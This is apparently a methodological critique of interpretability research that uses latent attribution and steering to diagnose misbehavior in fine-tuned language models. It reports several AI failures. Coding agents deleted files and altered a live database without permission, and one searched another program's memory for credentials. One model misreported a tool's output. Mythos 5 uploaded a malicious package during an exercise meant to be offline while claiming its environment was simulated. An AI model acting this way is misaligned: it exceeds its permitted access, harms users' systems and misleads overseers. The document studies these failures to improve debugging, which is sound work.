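The attribution formula can detect such a loss. If a latent is 3 below its average and has a gradient of +0.4, its score is −(0.4 × −3) = 1.2, as high as that of a latent that promotes the bad answer. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing only subtracted latents from the misaligned model and added them to the well-behaved one. Testing a protective latent requires the opposite changes, so it would appear irrelevant in their test. Steering every latent in both directions would fix this but take twice as much compute.

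The count may also include near-duplicates. Latents for outrage, alarm and hypocrisy could have similar directions, in which case steering with one partly steers with the others. Grouping the top 100 latents by the similarity of their directions would show how many distinct candidates there are, without running the model.

### Good answers to the same prompts

The paired completions control very well for one kind of harmless activity. Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so every latent was exactly as active before the good answer as before the bad one. In the first case study, a latent active on every prompt would have preceded 35 bad answers and 35 good ones, giving it an Ochiai score of 35 / √(35 × 70) = 0.707, the same as every other latent active throughout. Attribution can separate these latents because it also measures which answer each one favored.

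The subtraction can still hide a latent that promotes both answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing could reveal such latents just by publishing the separate scores, which they must already have calculated.

Because the formula uses a latent's average activation, it can also miss changes that appear on every prompt. Suppose fine-tuning raised a latent's activation from 1 to 4 on every prompt. If the average comes from the fine-tuned model, it is also 4, so the latent never exceeds it and scores zero. Activation difference would give it a score of 3. This could easily happen, since Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even on unrelated text.

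Dupre la Tour and Mossing say only that the average covers a large distribution of prompts. Repeating the ranking with an average from the model before fine-tuning would show whether the choice of average matters. But this would require a second model, and one of the method's attractions is that it needs only one.

### Joint effects and the random range

All the reported steering uses one latent at a time, so the results can't show whether the top latents are redundant, depend on each other or act separately. Suppressing the top ten together in the misaligned model would be a reasonable start. If that removes much more misbehavior than the sum of their separate effects, some of the latents are probably redundant. Suppressing ten random latents together at the same strength would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general.

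For single latents, the charts already include a gray zone that marks the typical range of effects from random latents. This control is valuable because it shows how much the results vary when a researcher steers with an arbitrary latent, including any noise from the grading. If the zone covers 95 percent of random latents, about five in every 100 ineffective latents would still fall outside it by chance. These false positives are equally likely in both lists, so they don't explain why attribution did better.

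But the random latents don't control for meaning. Most of them probably concern subjects such as cooking or punctuation, while many latents near the top of the attribution list concern anger, crime or cruelty. Adding almost any latent for cruelty might make a model's answers worse, even if it had nothing to do with the original failures. Vetter and colleagues found that, within their shortlist, a latent's description predicted its steering effect better than its rank did.

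A better comparison would use about 20 latents with similarly hostile meanings but low attribution scores. If steering with those latents worked just as well, the original result would reflect what the latents mean, not anything learned about these failures by using attribution.

### From steering to the original failures

The 53 and 40 percent figures show that the provocative latent can produce the misbehavior in a well-behaved model, but not that it produced the failures in the misaligned one. Suppressing latents in the misaligned model comes closer to testing this, and doing so reduced misbehavior for many of the top latents. But subtracting a direction can push an activation far below its ordinary level, and the headline figures for the provocative latent measure only the effect of adding it.

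Replacing the latent's activation with its average would be a more direct test, since the attribution score is supposed to predict the effect of that replacement. A researcher could collect 35 new prompts that sometimes lead to bad answers and run each one 20 times under 22 conditions: no change, the provocative latent set to its average, and each of 20 comparable random latents set to its average. This would produce 15,400 short completions, or 700 per condition. The random error in each failure rate would be about 2 percentage points, so the test could detect any effect large enough to matter for debugging. The original prompts would be a weaker test because the ranking that put this latent first was based on them.

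The same intervention could check the gradient estimates, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge can be poor. Measuring the true effect of the top 100 latents on all 70 completions would take 7,000 forward passes, and another 7,000 would cover 100 latents from further down the list.

Reading the original bad answers would be an even easier check. Steering with the provocative latent produces incendiary text, which a grader will naturally call misaligned. If the 35 original failures were also incendiary, the diagnosis is more plausible. If they were calm, polite and wrong, the latent probably produces a different kind of bad answer from the original failures. Two people could sort the original and steered answers by tone in an afternoon, without knowing which were which.

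The same latent ranked first in both case studies. The two misbehaviors may share a mechanism, or this latent may influence tone so strongly that it ranks first for many behaviors. Ranking latents for an unrelated contrast, such as long versus short answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

### From diagnosis to repair

Dupre la Tour and Mossing stop at steering and don't try to use what they found to repair either model. Any such repair would have to compete with further training on a few hundred harmless examples, which Wang and colleagues found efficiently restored alignment.

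A latent could still be useful for finding the training data responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a test of this kind on OLMo 2 7B, an open model that began complying with some harmful requests after training on preferences between answers. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to flag the examples responsible. After they removed those examples and retrained the model, it complied with harmful requests significantly less.

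If the training data of the model that endorsed users' beliefs is available, researchers could run the same test on the provocative latent. They would train one copy of the model without the examples that activate the latent most, another without an equal number of random examples, and a third without examples that a person chose by reading only the text. The third copy matters most because a person might spot the bad examples without any interpretability tool.

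### A diagnosis of destructive actions

The system card that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports Anthropic's investigation of a more realistic failure. As a coding agent, the model sometimes did serious damage without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The experiments used an earlier version of the model that did this more often.

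The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive action and let the model continue. They steered it with latents and with directions for personality traits and emotions. They derived the emotion directions from stories about characters feeling those emotions. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Directions for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

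They then checked the activations in transcripts without steering. The turns before a destructive action showed more of the positive emotions, and less of the negative emotions and careful traits, than harmless turns in similar transcripts. This observation agreed with the results of intervening, which makes the diagnosis fairly convincing. The explanation is also more surprising than "a latent for recklessness", so the researchers are less likely to have found it only because they expected it.

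| Item | Latent attribution | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | None; steering takes its place | None; steering takes its place |
| How researchers chose suspects | By attribution score | By apparent meaning |
| Estimate of missed causes | None | None |
| Harmless runs | Good answers to the same prompts | Harmless turns in similar transcripts |
| Joint effects | No test | No test |
| Random control | Range from random latents | None reported for this experiment |
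| Link to original failures | Suppression in the failing model | Steering just before real failures |
| Repair based on the diagnosis | None | None |

Anthropic's experiment connects the suspects to actual failures better, while the OpenAI study has the better control and a ranking that other researchers could score. Anthropic did compare adding each direction with subtracting it, which cancels any damage that both cause equally. The same system card describes random directions as a control in a different experiment, so Anthropic could easily have used that control here too.

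Comparing the results of adding and subtracting a latent can also hide its effect, because both can reduce the same behavior. In one session, a latent for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched another program's memory for credentials it needed to sign its work. Subtracting the latent made the model continue by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

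A developer who only subtracted the latent would conclude that it promotes the search, and one who only added it would conclude that it prevents the search. Latent attribution might miss the latent, because if both changes reduce a behavior, the behavior probably peaks near the latent's normal level, where the gradient is close to zero.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) describes an earlier case in which active latents suggested the wrong cause. A tool gave the model 492 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents related to deception were active, so the researchers first suspected that the model intended to deceive. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer overrode the tool's result. The deception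 latents became active on tokens after the wrong report, too late to have caused it. The published example covers one episode and includes no intervention to confirm the graph.

Neither system card describes a repair based on these findings. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to explain how training had changed the rates of misbehavior, but couldn't trace the changes to particular latents. A latent's effect on behavior often changed during training, and the size of that effect wasn't clearly related to how much the latent's activity had risen or fallen. This is more evidence against ranking by activation difference. Searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behavior sometimes worked better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

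Mythos 5 was also responsible for the most serious incident that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During a security exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers examined its activations and found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. They treated this as only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts, which seems right for such a small difference.

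The stronger evidence came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the harmful behavior 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it found that a version of the model trained on a wider range of alignment exercises was less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence. That version averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Both versions came from the same partly trained model, so comparing them is a reasonably direct test of a repair, and it didn't require knowing which component was at fault.
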